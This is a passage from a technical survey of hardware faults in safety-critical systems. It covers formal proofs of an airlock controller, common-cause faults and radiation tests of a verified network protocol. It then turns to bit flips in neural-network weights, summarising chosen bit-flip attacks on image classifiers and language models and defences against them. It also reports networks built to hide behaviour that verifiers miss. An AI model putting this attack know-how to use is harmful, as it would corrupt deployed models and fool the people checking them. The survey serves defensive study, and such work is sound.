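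Tests with random errors show only what usually happens, so the team also used a model checker to check every possible single error. An error could corrupt the sparse circuit's answer only if it came in the last 5 of the 20 steps, because all earlier errors died out before the circuit finished. In the dense circuit, an error at any step could corrupt the answer.

However, a half-adder needs only two gates. If each had a 1% chance of error, its output would average 0.02 wrong bits, a fifth of the sparse circuit's figure. Mayo and colleagues chose larger networks to represent more complex designs that nobody can check exhaustively. The experiment is good evidence that wiring affects how errors spread, but not that extra logic makes a simple controller safer.

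### Whether formal design protects against unforeseen faults

Mayo and colleagues also hypothesize, much more broadly, that designs made suitable for formal analysis will resist unforeseen faults. They compare such designs to living things, which evolution has made stable under many kinds of disturbance without any proof. Formal tools can analyze only designs with bounded behavior, and they expect this restriction to limit the spread of errors, as sparse wiring does.

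Their evidence comes from software. Attackers hired to break into a drone's control software had so little success that people called it "unhackable". Its developers had written it in a restricted language that rules out basic memory errors. Random testing found hundreds of errors in mainstream C compilers but none in the core of CompCert, a compiler developed in a theorem prover. Woodcock and colleagues (2009) found fewer faults when developers began with a formal model, even if they did no proofs afterward. By contrast, the LLVM compiler system received some formal analysis only after its design was complete, and random testing suggests it is no more robust than other compilers.

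None of this involves broken hardware, since the attacks and random tests were meant to find mistakes in programs. CompCert's proof covers its core, so the core's clean record is roughly what we would expect from the proof, not an additional benefit. Developers who begin with a formal model may also be more careful in other ways. The researchers selected both half-adders from random networks, and the two differed in their number of connections, not in whether anyone had used formal methods to design them.

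Some evidence against the hypothesis comes from the same laboratory. According to the 2011 slides from Sandia National Laboratories, adapting a system to one set of disturbances makes it more fragile to others. The slides give electrical blackouts and financial panics as examples of rare but catastrophic failures in highly engineered systems. Driscoll (2011) similarly warns in *Validation and Verification of Safety-Critical Integrated Distributed Systems* that systems designed for theoretical worst cases can be too brittle. The three-bit airlock controller has a mild form of this problem. It drops the crew's authorization after every detected flip, so under heavy radiation it might never open the door.

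A direct test of the hypothesis would inject the same hardware faults into two versions of one controller, only one of them designed with formal methods. Mayo and colleagues ask for more data from real systems. Until someone collects it, the hypothesis is a reason to prefer analyzable designs, but it does not justify claiming a lower residual risk.

### Command interleaving

Williams starts from the opposite end. Instead of asking which requirements survive a given fault, the method arranges a dangerous operation so that no two independent faults can complete it. The program and the hardware take turns to advance, and they need information from outside the system to do so. Applied to the airlock, the sequence would be:

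1. The door's drive unit begins in a state in which it can't even accept settings. When the crew's authorization arrives, the program makes the drive ready to accept them.
2. Sensors report that the inner door is closed and the pressures match. The program then configures the drive, using data that came with the authorization.
3. The crew sends the command to open. The program checks that all three messages have arrived and passes on the data the drive needs, and the drive opens the door.

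The messages must come from at least two independent sources, and the system must not store copies of their codes. If a particle makes the program jump ahead to the instructions that open the door, the drive doesn't respond because it has no settings yet. If a second particle also flips the flag in the final check, the program continues as if all three messages had arrived, but it still has no data to pass to the drive.

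The protection therefore comes more from the missing information than from the number of checks. Rushby's *A Comparison of Bus Architectures for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2001) describes a similar effect in computer networks. A faulty computer can send any message, but it can't forge another computer's digital signature without that computer's key. The mechanical locks on nuclear weapons also rely on a pattern that accidents are very unlikely to produce.

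Williams supports the claim with tables that cover the hardware and software states and show how far one fault could advance the system and whether another could finish the operation. For example, a short circuit could make the drive ready to accept settings. The tables mark the later steps as impossible because damage can't supply the right settings or the contents of a message.

"Impossible" here means extremely unlikely. If the missing data were 32 random bits, a random value would have about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching. The tables also hold only if no short circuit can power the door's motor directly, which depends on the wiring, not the logic. The protection weakens as the operation proceeds, because once the drive has its settings and the controller is waiting for the final command, only the data in that command is missing.

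The tables are a handwritten argument, with no machine-checked proof or physical test. Checking the same states and faults with a model checker would be a useful next step, because people easily overlook a combination. Williams excludes three or more faults, and faults that stop the program from running. The method also does not protect against cyberattacks or people who misuse a trusted channel.

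### Two faults with one cause

The claim about two faults applies only if they are independent. Williams gives a formula for one part of the design, an input that the controller keeps switched off until it expects a signal. A false signal then does harm only if one fault switches the input on and another produces the signal. Let *P*_E be the chance of the first fault and *P*_S the chance of an error in either of the two circuit elements that could produce the signal. Then

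> *P*_F = *P*_E × 2*P*_S = 2*P*_E²,

if *P*_S equals *P*_E. With a chance of one in a million for each fault, the result is 2 × 10⁻¹², or two in a trillion.

Williams argues that the elements have the same size, orientation and manufacturing process, so particles should flip them equally often. That supports setting *P*_S equal to *P*_E, but it doesn't show that the flips are independent. Elements on one chip share a power supply and a temperature, and if they are close together, one particle may upset both.

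Suppose a fraction *β* of the faults that switch the input on also produce the false signal. The total becomes approximately

> *P*_F ≈ *βP*_E + 2*P*_E².

| Share of faults with a common cause | Chance of both faults |
|---|---|
| None | 2 in a trillion |
| 1 in a million | 3 in a trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million |

If 1% of faults share a cause, the risk is 5,000 times what the formula gives. Requiring a second fault then reduces the original one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 100 instead of 500,000. The common-cause term is the larger one once *β* exceeds two in a million. To show by testing, with 95% confidence, that *β* is below that level, engineers would have to observe about 1.5 million faults of the first kind, none of which also caused the second.

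Faults can also be linked when no single particle causes both. Suppose each fault's average chance of one in a million comes entirely from the 1% of missions that meet a solar storm. During a storm, each fault has a chance of one in 10,000, and the formula gives 2 × 10⁻⁸. Averaged over all missions, this is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 100 times the original result, even though the faults are independent within each storm.

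NASA's *Test Stories* describes a common cause of failure on a space shuttle. During launch preparations in May 2008, one of the shuttle's four main computers began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later, another computer disagreed as well, and during troubleshooting the remaining two disagreed with each other. All four computers were working correctly, but a diode had cracked in a unit that sent them data, and the crack shortened some of the electrical pulses. The computers' receivers differed slightly in sensitivity, so they stopped detecting the pulses at different times as the crack widened. Counting the four computers as four independent protections would leave out the unit they shared.

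### Radiation tests of a verified protocol

A fault model can also be wrong about what a single fault does. The best-documented case concerns the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for connecting computers in cars and aircraft. Under its protocol, TTP/C, each computer, or node, sends messages in time slots fixed in advance. The nodes also track which other nodes are working, so they can ignore one that fails.

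Rushby reports that by 2001 Holger Pfeifer had formally verified the part of the protocol that keeps this list, but only under the architecture's standard fault model. That model assumed that, even with a transmission fault, either all the working nodes would receive a message correctly or none would. It also assumed that no node would send outside its time slot and that at most one would become faulty per round of messages.

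Researchers then tested the protocol with fault injection, which means causing or simulating hardware faults on purpose. Sivencrona, Johannessen and colleagues (2003), in *Heavy-Ion Fault Injections in the Time-Triggered Communication Protocol*, exposed one node to heavy ions in networks of four and five nodes. Faults in that node could disrupt nodes that were working correctly and endanger the whole network. NASA describes the most common way this happened:

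1. An ion corrupted a register that the node used to keep time.
2. The node sent a message slightly too early or too late.
3. If the message was early, nodes whose clocks ran slightly fast accepted it, and nodes with slower clocks rejected it.
4. The two groups now had different lists of working nodes, so they stopped communicating with each other.
5. The smaller group was supposed to shut down and leave the larger one running. In some runs, the faulty node kept transmitting and split the remaining nodes again, until the whole system failed.

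This happened in several of many thousands of runs. It did not contradict Pfeifer's proof, because the fault model did not include messages that some nodes accept and others reject. In the notation above, A ⊆ K was true and F ⊆ A was false. The protocol's method for synchronizing clocks, which Pfeifer and two colleagues had verified separately, could have tolerated the bad timing. But it relied on the list of working nodes, which could not, so the separate proof was of little use against this fault.

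The remedy was to connect the nodes through central hubs in a star layout. Each hub contains a guardian, a device that has the schedule and can cut off a node that transmits at the wrong time. In *Evaluation of Fault Handling of the Time-Triggered Architecture*, Ademaj, Sivencrona and colleagues (2003) repeated the experiments that had caused trouble and saw no errors spread from the faulty node. Later versions of the chip also added parity checks and other protections.

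After the experiments, Pfeifer and von Henke (2007), in *Modular Formal Analysis of the Central Guardian in the Time-Triggered Architecture*, called the original assumptions a "rather optimistic fault hypothesis". They produced machine-checked proofs that, with guardians, the nodes communicate correctly under a weaker fault model, which allows a wider range of node failures. Unlike the old proof, the new ones depend on the guardians working properly.

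### Whether a fault model is just another assumption

A skeptic could say that including hardware faults in a proof only replaces one assumption with another. A normal proof assumes that the hardware works, and a proof with faults assumes that it fails only in certain ways. Nobody has proved either assumption, and tests of TTP/C refuted one assumption about how hardware fails.

For the same design and requirement, a proof that includes faults rests on a weaker assumption than one that assumes the hardware never fails. Hardware that never fails also satisfies the weaker assumption, so the new proof covers every case the old one did and more. With the new proof, *q*_H in the inequality for the chance of harm has to include only faults outside the model. For the three-bit airlock, *q*_H no longer includes single flips in the state bits, but it still includes double flips and flips elsewhere.

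Guardians, checks and extra memory can fail in their own ways, and any unproved code in them becomes part of the trusted base. Proofs also become harder as the fault model allows more faults. In a controller with 1,000 stored bits that runs for 1,000 steps, a single flip can happen in a million ways and a pair of flips in about 500 billion. Buzhinsky (2019) made such proofs feasible for a model of a nuclear power plant's protection system only by removing components that did not affect the requirement and using the symmetry between redundant parts.

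Rushby recommends that the proof allow a faulty unit to do anything. No experiment can then reveal a kind of misbehavior that the proof left out. The designers still have to assume a maximum number of faulty units and show that units fail independently. They also need more hardware. Without digital signatures, synchronizing clocks when *a* units are arbitrarily faulty takes at least 3*a* + 1 units, so four for one fault and seven for two. An airliner may be able to carry the extra units, but Williams notes that some small devices lack the space and power even for ordinary protections against radiation.

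Fault models also have an advantage over specifications because experiments can prove a fault model wrong. An ion beam can reveal a fault that the model omits, but no comparable instrument can find a missing requirement. Sandia researchers also simulate the damaged part of a circuit with continuous voltages to find which bits a given dose of radiation would flip, then add those flips to the formal model. When the TTP/C tests failed, engineers could narrow down the problem by checking which of the proof's stated assumptions the faulty node had violated.

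Experiments are much weaker at confirming a fault model. According to Rushby, testing and fault injection can directly support claims of failure rates down to about one per 10,000 or 100,000 hours, while critical aircraft functions need less than one per billion hours. Evidence for the lower rate also depends on analysis. In *An Overview of the Time Triggered Architecture*, Rushby therefore separates the proof that the system works if the fault model holds from the probability calculation that estimates how likely the model is to hold.

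A fault model does need evidence of its own, as the objection says, but it is still better than assuming perfect hardware. How much better depends on the environment. For radiation, engineers can measure how often bits flip and which ones flip together, so a fault model can be both narrow enough to prove something useful and realistic enough to trust. For a circuit board in a fire, the only safe assumption is that the board may send any signal at any time, which makes it impossible to prove any requirement on the board's own output. A proof can then succeed only if it relies on something like a code stored elsewhere, which the fire can't supply, or a physical barrier that the fire can't destroy too soon.

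## Bit flips in the stored weights of neural networks

The airlock controller with three state bits can detect any single flip in them, but a neural network's weights have no such protection. Almost every pattern of bits is a valid number, so the processor multiplies by a corrupted weight just as it would by the correct one. The harm depends on which bit flips, how the network stores its numbers, and how later layers process the result.

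### How number formats set the damage

A common format for weights is the 32-bit floating-point number, a kind of scientific notation in base 2. One bit holds the sign, eight hold an exponent *E*, and the other 23 hold a fraction *F* between 0 and 1. Apart from a few special cases, the value is

> ± (1 + *F*) × 2ᴱ⁻¹²⁷.

A weight of 0.5 is 1 × 2⁻¹, so *E* is 126, or 01111110 in binary. If the first of these bits flips, *E* becomes 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Other flips in the same weight do far less:

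| Bit that flips | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |

The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, a range that includes nearly all the weights in a typical network. Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 only makes a weight smaller, so the dangerous flips go from 0 to 1. Shorter floating-point formats have the same weakness. In a common 16-bit format with five exponent bits, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768.

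Quantization limits how much a bit flip can change a weight. Engineers often store a trained network's weights as 8-bit integers to save memory and time. The weights in one tensor (an array, such as all the weights of a layer) usually share a scale factor, and each weight is its integer times that factor. *DeepNcode* (Velčický, Breier and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way of storing the integers, called two's complement. The top bit counts as −128 and the others as 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The integer 85 is 01010101, or 64 + 16 + 4 + 1. If its top bit flips, it becomes 85 − 128 = −43.

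Suppose the largest weight in a tensor is 0.5, stored as the signed 8-bit integer 127. Flipping the top bit of a weight of 0.33 then changes it to −0.17. No flip can produce a stored value below −128, which is barely larger in magnitude than the tensor's largest weight.

### How one altered weight changes the answer

Suppose a corrupted 32-bit weight gives one unit a very large output *M*. A unit in the next layer multiplies *M* by a weight *v* and adds its other inputs, which are negligible by comparison. Many networks then apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With ReLU, the second unit's output is about *vM* if *v* is positive and zero if *v* is negative.

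The same thing happens in each later layer, so the final score for class *c* is about *k*_c × *M*, where *k*_c depends on the weights but not on the picture. *M* varies from picture to picture, but it multiplies every score by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. The network therefore outputs the class with the largest *k*_c almost every time. In the airlock, a network that checks for sealed suits might approve everyone in front of the camera.

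Smaller errors often fade. ReLU removes an error that makes a unit's output negative. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in *Terminal Brain Damage*. In a small network that recognized handwritten digits, about 50% of the weights had a bit whose flip alone cut accuracy by more than a tenth. When they replaced ReLU with a function that lets negative values through, the share rose to 99%.

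An error near the end of a network has less chance to fade, as in the sparsely wired adding circuits that Sandia tested. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped bits in the intermediate results of language models. Microsoft's Phi, one of the models, has 32 successive blocks of layers. Its accuracy on science questions stayed between 81.3% and 82.2% when the flip was in any of the first 29 blocks, but fell to between 80.2% and 80.4% when it was in one of the last three. Steps that reduce many numbers to fewer were the most sensitive, probably because they concentrate an error that wider layers would spread out.

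A network with a flipped bit usually still produces an answer that looks normal, because its last step picks the highest score, and any set of ordinary numbers has one. But a sum above about 3.4 × 10³⁸ becomes "infinity" in the 32-bit floating-point format, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives "not a number". Software can check for both values, so the flips that cause the largest errors may be the easiest to catch.

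A bit flip can also make a language model's answers wrong while leaving them in the expected form. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) used five methods to choose potentially harmful bits in 8-bit language models, then flipped them one at a time. With one method, 61 of 64 flips left the model Llama-2-7B answering every multiple-choice question with a letter from A to D. Sixteen of the 64 made it answer "A" to more than half of the questions. Many of these flips reduced the model's accuracy by less than a tenth, so an accuracy test alone could have missed them. Another method mostly chose flips that produced blanks, line breaks or other text instead of a letter, which a user would notice at once.

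Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped random bits in models that solved math problems or wrote code. At low error rates, most wrong answers were fluent but contained faulty reasoning, while at high rates the models produced meaningless strings. In the coding tests, this change came abruptly above one flip per billion bits, or about 110 flips in a model with seven billion 16-bit weights.

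At the lowest rate in the study, one flip per trillion bits, such a model would average only 0.1 flips, so most of its wrong answers were probably mistakes it would have made anyway. This weakens the evidence that a few flips tend to damage reasoning in particular. It also shows how hard it would be to tell from a wrong answer whether a bit had flipped.

Language models keep some intermediate results in memory for reuse, and bit flips there can be as hard to notice as flips in the weights. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) includes a test in which a policy required the model to refuse certain requests. One bit position was flipped in 30 trials, and after 11 of those flips the model gave the refusal and then added a medical claim. The study recommends checking the stored data instead of watching the model's output.

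### A radiation test of inference hardware

In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) put a small computer in a proton beam while it ran an image classifier. It repeatedly classified the same ten pictures, in batches of 100. In one batch, the first 61 answers were right and the other 39 were all "bird", although none of the pictures showed a bird.

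The wrong answers arrived every 23 to 24 milliseconds, just as the right ones had. The system log contained no related message, and the memory test and power readings were normal. The program was still running, so a watchdog, a device that restarts a computer when it freezes, would not have reacted. The team caught the error only because they knew what was in each picture.

The argument about *M* predicts a constant answer, but nobody knows whether the fault was in the weights, the instructions or the circuits that did the arithmetic. The seven interruptions of service and two episodes of wrong answers all occurred with a wide beam that covered the memory chips as well as the processor. None occurred with a narrower beam aimed mainly at the processor. This difference suggests that the memory was at fault, but accumulated radiation could also explain it, because the team used the narrow beam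 first. The team kept the answers from only 62 of the 83 completed batches, so there may have been other silent errors.

### Random flips and chosen flips

Suppose a fraction *φ* of a network's bits would each cause harm if flipped. The chance that *N* random flips hit at least one harmful bit is 1 − (1 − *φ*)ᴺ. If *φ* is tiny, the network will pass most tests with random faults. An adversary who can choose which bit to flip needs only one harmful bit, so a network can tolerate thousands of random errors and still fail after one chosen flip.

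Early results were reassuring because they concerned random errors. Hong and colleagues cite an image classifier that lost no more than 5% accuracy when random errors corrupted 2,600 of its 2.5 million weights. They then looked for the worst single flips in 19 image classifiers, trying every bit in the smaller networks and a sample in the larger ones. A complete search of VGG16, one of the larger networks, would have taken about 942 days.

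In most of the networks, between 40% and 50% of the weights had a bit that reduced accuracy by more than 10% when flipped alone. This was nearly always the top exponent bit. Most networks also had at least one weight where a single flip reduced accuracy by more than 90%. Making a network wider did not change the share of vulnerable weights, and two common training techniques that keep weights small barely reduced it.

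These figures also give a rough estimate for random flips. In VGG16, 42.1% of the sampled weights were vulnerable, each through one of its 32 bits, so about 1.3% of random flips would be harmful. After 52 random flips, there would be about an even chance that at least one was harmful. If an aircraft stored VGG16's 138 million weights without error correction, in static memory like that in Saab's flight experiment, about five bits would flip per hour at cruising altitude, and a harmful flip would occur roughly every 14 hours.

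Hong and colleagues simulated their bit flips, but in *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar caused real ones in the memory of an Nvidia A6000, a graphics processor that many companies use to run neural networks. They tested five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Flipping the top exponent bit of one weight cut average accuracy from 71.26% to 0.08%, about the same as guessing at random among the test's 1,000 categories. Flipping a fraction bit changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

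The 0.08% is the average of each network's worst result in 50 attempts, each of which affected a different weight. The worst of the first two attempts removed an average of 20% of a network's accuracy, and the worst of the first eight removed more than 99%. The demonstration also assumes that the processor's error correction is off, which is the default setting. The same methods produced no flips on two other Nvidia processors, so the result shows what one flip can do to a network, not how vulnerable graphics processors are in general.

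Quantized networks can also fail after a few chosen flips. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack on a quantized ResNet-18 image classifier in which flipping 13 of 93 million bits cut accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. The chance that 13 random flips would hit exactly those bits is less than one in 10⁹³. Other sets of 13 bits might do similar damage, but any practical number of random tests would probably not find one.

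Even deliberately chosen flips vary widely in their effects. One method that Wang and colleagues tested selected 64 bits in each model. In Mistral-7B, 62 of the 64 flips at least halved the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. In Gemma-2-2B, the same method found no flip that reduced accuracy by even a tenth, though another method found three that at least halved it. A model that withstands the flips chosen by one method may therefore still be vulnerable to others.

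### What average results hide

Most studies of random faults report an average. Huang and colleagues flipped one random bit at a time in three language models with 16-bit weights. Flips in the weights lowered average accuracy by up to 1.9 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and 5 points on a test of writing code. (Flips in intermediate results were worse on multiple choice, costing up to about 4.25 points.)

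Without faults, the models averaged 42.4% on the coding test. A 5-point drop in that average could mean that every flip made the model slightly worse, or that one flip in eight ruined it and the others had no effect. A safety engineer would treat these cases very differently.

*Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights. Each trial flipped three in every 10,000 bits at random, more than 100,000 flips in total, and measured the model's perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Most trials stayed near the normal level, but in 26, or 5.2%, perplexity rose above 100, and the worst reached 6,442. The paper also reports single flips that could cause such a failure by themselves. The average over these trials would be almost useless for judging whether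 a system meets a required failure rate of one in a million.

The effects of a fault that sets weights to zero can be just as uneven, even though it can't create a huge number. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (Dangarikar and Merkel, 2026) tested a small digit-recognition network trained to resist deliberately altered pictures. With 40% of its weights stuck at zero, the network averaged 70% accuracy over five runs, with a standard deviation of 31 percentage points. It also began to fail at lower fault rates than a network with ordinary training. Training a network to resist bad inputs can therefore make it less resistant to bad weights, although five runs of one small network are limited evidence.

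### Where quantization protects and where it doesn't

Researchers have often treated quantization, which stores weights at low precision, as a defense, with some justification. Hong and colleagues found that it reduced the share of vulnerable weights in a digit-recognition network from 50% to between 1% and 2%. However, a quantized network still keeps some numbers at higher precision. In image classifiers, these are mainly the biases, the extra weights *b* that each unit adds to its sum. They often remain 32-bit integers because they take up little space and rounding them would shift every output.

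A bit flip in a 32-bit bias can change a unit's sum far more than a flip in an 8-bit weight. A flip changes an 8-bit weight by at most 128, and the 8-bit input it multiplies is at most 255, so the sum changes by at most 128 × 255 = 32,640. A flip in bit *k* of a 32-bit bias changes the sum by 2ᵏ, counting from *k* = 0. Seventeen of the 32 bits therefore change it by 32,768 or more, and the highest changes it by about two billion. An altered bias also affects the sum on every input, while an altered weight has no effect when the input it multiplies is zero.

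In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (November 2026), Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues flipped random bits in each tensor of six quantized networks that classify images or speech, and calculated the expected squared change in the network's final scores. This change was 65 to 12,000 times as large for a flip in the median bias tensor as for a flip in the median 8-bit tensor.

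The same contrast held for accuracy. In ResNet18, the median flip in a high-precision tensor lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, while the median flip in an 8-bit tensor did not lower it. The median high-precision flip also changed 54% of the network's intermediate values by more than a tenth, compared with 1% for the median 8-bit flip.

The 8-bit tensors held between 90.3% and 99.8% of the six networks' parameter bits. A uniformly random flip therefore lands elsewhere between 0.2% and 9.7% of the time. The risk grows as flips accumulate:

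| Share of bits outside the 8-bit tensors | Chance that one random flip lands there | Chance that at least one of 64 does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1 in 500 | 12% |
| 9.7% | About 1 in 10 | 99.9% |

This small share can cause much of the average damage. If every tensor behaved like the median of its kind, flips outside the 8-bit tensors would cause between 12% and 99.9% of the expected squared change, depending on the network. The lower figure comes from combining the smallest share with the smallest ratio, and the higher figure from combining the largest of each.

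When Abumandour and colleagues flipped up to 64 bits at random across all the parameters, median accuracy barely changed in five of the six networks. The exception was DS-CNN, a very small speech network with 9.7% of its bits at high precision. Its accuracy fell to chance, the level reached by always choosing the most common class, in 33.4% of runs. When the researchers confined the flips to high-precision tensors, 32 or fewer flips reduced each of the six networks to chance in at least 89.8% of runs.

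Quantization may not make a random flip any less likely to cause harm in a network as small as DS-CNN. High-precision values, including the biases, make up 9.7% of the quantized network's bits, and most flips in them do serious damage. In the 32-bit version of VGG16, only 1.3% of bits are harmful. Quantization still helps by reducing the memory to roughly a quarter, which gives particles fewer bits to hit. Storing the weights in four bits would raise the high-precision share to about 18%, because the biases would stay the same size.

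Large language models are different because their 8-bit weights hold over 99.96% of the bits. With 64 random flips per run, at least one would land outside those weights in less than 3% of runs. But in the four language models that Abumandour and colleagues tested, random flips reduced accuracy to chance in up to 12.5% of runs. Most of the failures in the worst of these models must therefore have come from flips in the quantized tensors. One possible cause is the scale factors, if they count as part of those tensors, since changing one alters every weight that shares it.

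Quantization protects against most random flips because it limits how much a flip can change each quantized weight, and those weights hold most of the bits. It does not protect the numbers that stay at high precision, and it offers much less protection against an attacker who chooses which bits to flip.

### What defenses achieve

Error-correcting memory is the most direct defense against random flips. Lin and colleagues report that on the A6000 GPU it takes up 6.5% of the memory and slows neural networks by 3% to 10%. An adversary may still be able to defeat it by flipping several bits in one memory word.

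Another option is to store the check bits inside the weights. *SANAI* (2026) does this with a secret key that determines how the code groups the weights. One test used bit flips chosen to make a network mistake one class for another. The protection reduced their success rate to near zero for almost all pairs of classes, though a few still succeeded.

Velčický and colleagues store weights in longer codes, for much the same reason that the airlock controller has three state bits instead of two. In ordinary 4-bit storage, one flip changes 5 (0101) to −3 (1101). In an example of their seven-bit code, the same change takes seven flips. Known attacks needed up to 7.6 times as many flips against 4-bit networks and 12.4 times as many against 8-bit ones. The codes increase memory use by at least 50%, and the protection depends on the decoding program remaining intact.

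Engineers can also limit the size of a unit's output. Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU with a version that never exceeds 6, and the share of vulnerable weights in the image classifier AlexNet fell from 47% to 3%. This works against the huge values that exponent flips create in 32-bit weights. Abumandour and colleagues tried a similar method against flips in the biases of quantized networks, but it did not help. Those networks already limit their outputs to the 8-bit range, and a corrupted bias can hold a whole group of outputs at the limit on every input, an error that clipping does not correct.

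Other defenses try to detect a fault after it happens. Velčický and colleagues describe two that store a checksum or similar summary of the weights and compare it with the weights while the network runs. In ResNet-18, one detected 96.1% of attacks and the other 100%, with less than 1% extra computation. The first fails if one more flip alters the checksum. Abumandour and colleagues point out that most parameter defenses cover the weights but not the biases, so a high detection rate may not apply to the most damaging flips.

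Rahaman and colleagues instead monitor the network's intermediate values for unusual patterns. Their system detected up to 98% of attacks on image networks and between 74% and 95% on language models. It adds about 10% to the running time and less than 4% to the chip's area. It also resets suspicious weights to more typical values, which are not necessarily the correct ones. This restored image networks almost completely but language models only in part.

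Repeating a calculation does little against a corrupted weight, because the second run uses the same wrong number. Huang and colleagues suggest generating a language model's first word twice and comparing the results, which could detect a brief arithmetic error but not a flip that is still in memory. Abumandour and colleagues found a similar limit when they used a second, smaller network as a checker. After 20 flips in each network, the two disagreed on more than 96% of inputs, which made the fault easy to detect. But the system responded to each disagreement by rerunning the main network, which gave the same wrong answer. To recover, it would have needed to reload the weights from an undamaged copy.

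## What proofs about neural networks assume

Checksums and monitors catch many flipped weights, but they don't show how a network will behave if they miss a flip, or if there is no flip. Researchers can prove some facts about a network's behavior, and one recent tool includes bit flips in the proof. These proofs cover far less than a proof about a controller, mainly because nobody can write most of a network's specification.

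### A region of inputs and a set of outputs

Most proofs about networks show that for every input in a stated region, the output lies in a stated set. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. It uses 45 small networks, each with 300 hidden neurons (the units between input and output) and about 13,000 parameters (weights and biases).

Each network takes five numbers that describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder:

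- *ρ*, the distance to the intruder in feet
- *θ*, the direction to the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading in radians
- *ψ*, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own
- *v*_own and *v*_int, the two speeds in feet per second

The network returns five scores, one each for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties that these networks should have. The third concerns an intruder close ahead and approaching almost head-on:

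> If 1,500 ≤ *ρ* ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ *θ* ≤ 0.06, *ψ* ≥ 3.10, *v*_own ≥ 980 and *v*_int ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

The region contains infinitely many encounters, so testing could never cover it, but it is still a tiny part of what the network has to handle. At these speeds, the aircraft would close the distance between them in less than a second. The property also does not specify which way to turn, so a network that always advised a strong left turn would satisfy it.

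The 2017 checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest between more recent verification tools. The ACAS Xu part had 186 combinations of a network and a property, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools settled all of them, proving the property in 139 and refuting it in 47. Each refutation comes with an encounter in which the network breaks the property.

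### When nobody can write the specification

ACAS Xu is unusual because engineers trained its networks to reproduce a table of scores much larger than the networks themselves, so many encounters have a written right answer. No such table exists for recognizing objects in photographs, because nobody can write down the correct label for every possible arrangement of pixels.

Developers of vision networks use labeled examples in place of a logical specification. The examples do not amount to one, because they give the right answer only for the pictures in the training data. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) count writing logical specifications for such networks among the main obstacles to verifying systems that rely on cameras.

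What researchers usually prove about an image classifier is local robustness. They take one picture and a small number *ε*, and show that the label stays the same for every picture whose values all lie within *ε* of the original. One network in the 2026 competition sorts small color pictures into ten classes. It labeled 83.5% of 10,000 test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of them, a verifier also proved that the label would survive any change of up to two brightness levels out of 255 in each of the picture's 3,072 values. (For another 6.6%, the verifier ran out of time.)

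The altered pictures look the same as the original to a person. Together, the neighborhoods of all 10,000 test pictures contain fewer than one in 10⁵²⁰⁰ of the possible pictures of that size. Most of the rest are meaningless noise, but the next photograph from a real camera will almost certainly be outside the neighborhoods too. Training for wider neighborhoods also reduces accuracy. The same type of network, trained to withstand changes of eight levels, labeled only 57.2% of the pictures correctly, and the share with a proof fell to 35.5%.

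Robustness is also different from correctness. A network that labels every picture a cat is perfectly robust, because its answer never changes. A bit flip that makes a network always answer "bird" therefore increases its robustness, even though it makes the network useless.

Peper and colleagues specify what the whole system should do, such as get a simulated car to the top of a hill, so that they don't have to specify pictures. They record how often and how badly the camera network misjudges the car's position and build a set of models that covers those errors with a chosen confidence. A model checker then finds the highest failure probability for any model in the set.

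That figure holds only where the errors follow the same pattern, and a change of lighting or scenery can alter that pattern. Peper and colleagues therefore collect data in the new environment and estimate the chance that it still fits the set of models. They can then state, with confidence 1 − *γ*, that the system is safe with probability at least 1 − *β*. This treats premise E, about the environment, as something to measure, but it requires enough data from the new environment, which weapon designers don't have for accidents.

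### Exact arithmetic and correct tools

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, while the computer that runs it rounds after every operation. Rounding makes the result depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Processors that perform many additions in parallel may change the order from one run to the next.

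In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity proved that bounds that are correct for a network's real-number function can be wrong for the program that runs the network. They also built networks to exploit this difference, including one that recognized 98.11% of handwritten digits in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Every verifier they tested missed the hidden behavior in some of these networks.

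Rounding in an ordinary network shifts the scores only slightly, so it matters only when two scores are nearly tied. As with the false proofs that Lean's kernel accepted, the danger is greater if a supplier might be hostile. Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the order of operations, the precision and the rounding used when the network runs. A verifier that follows the same order can then give bounds that hold for the running program. Fixing these conditions should be easier on a small dedicated processor than on a graphics processor.

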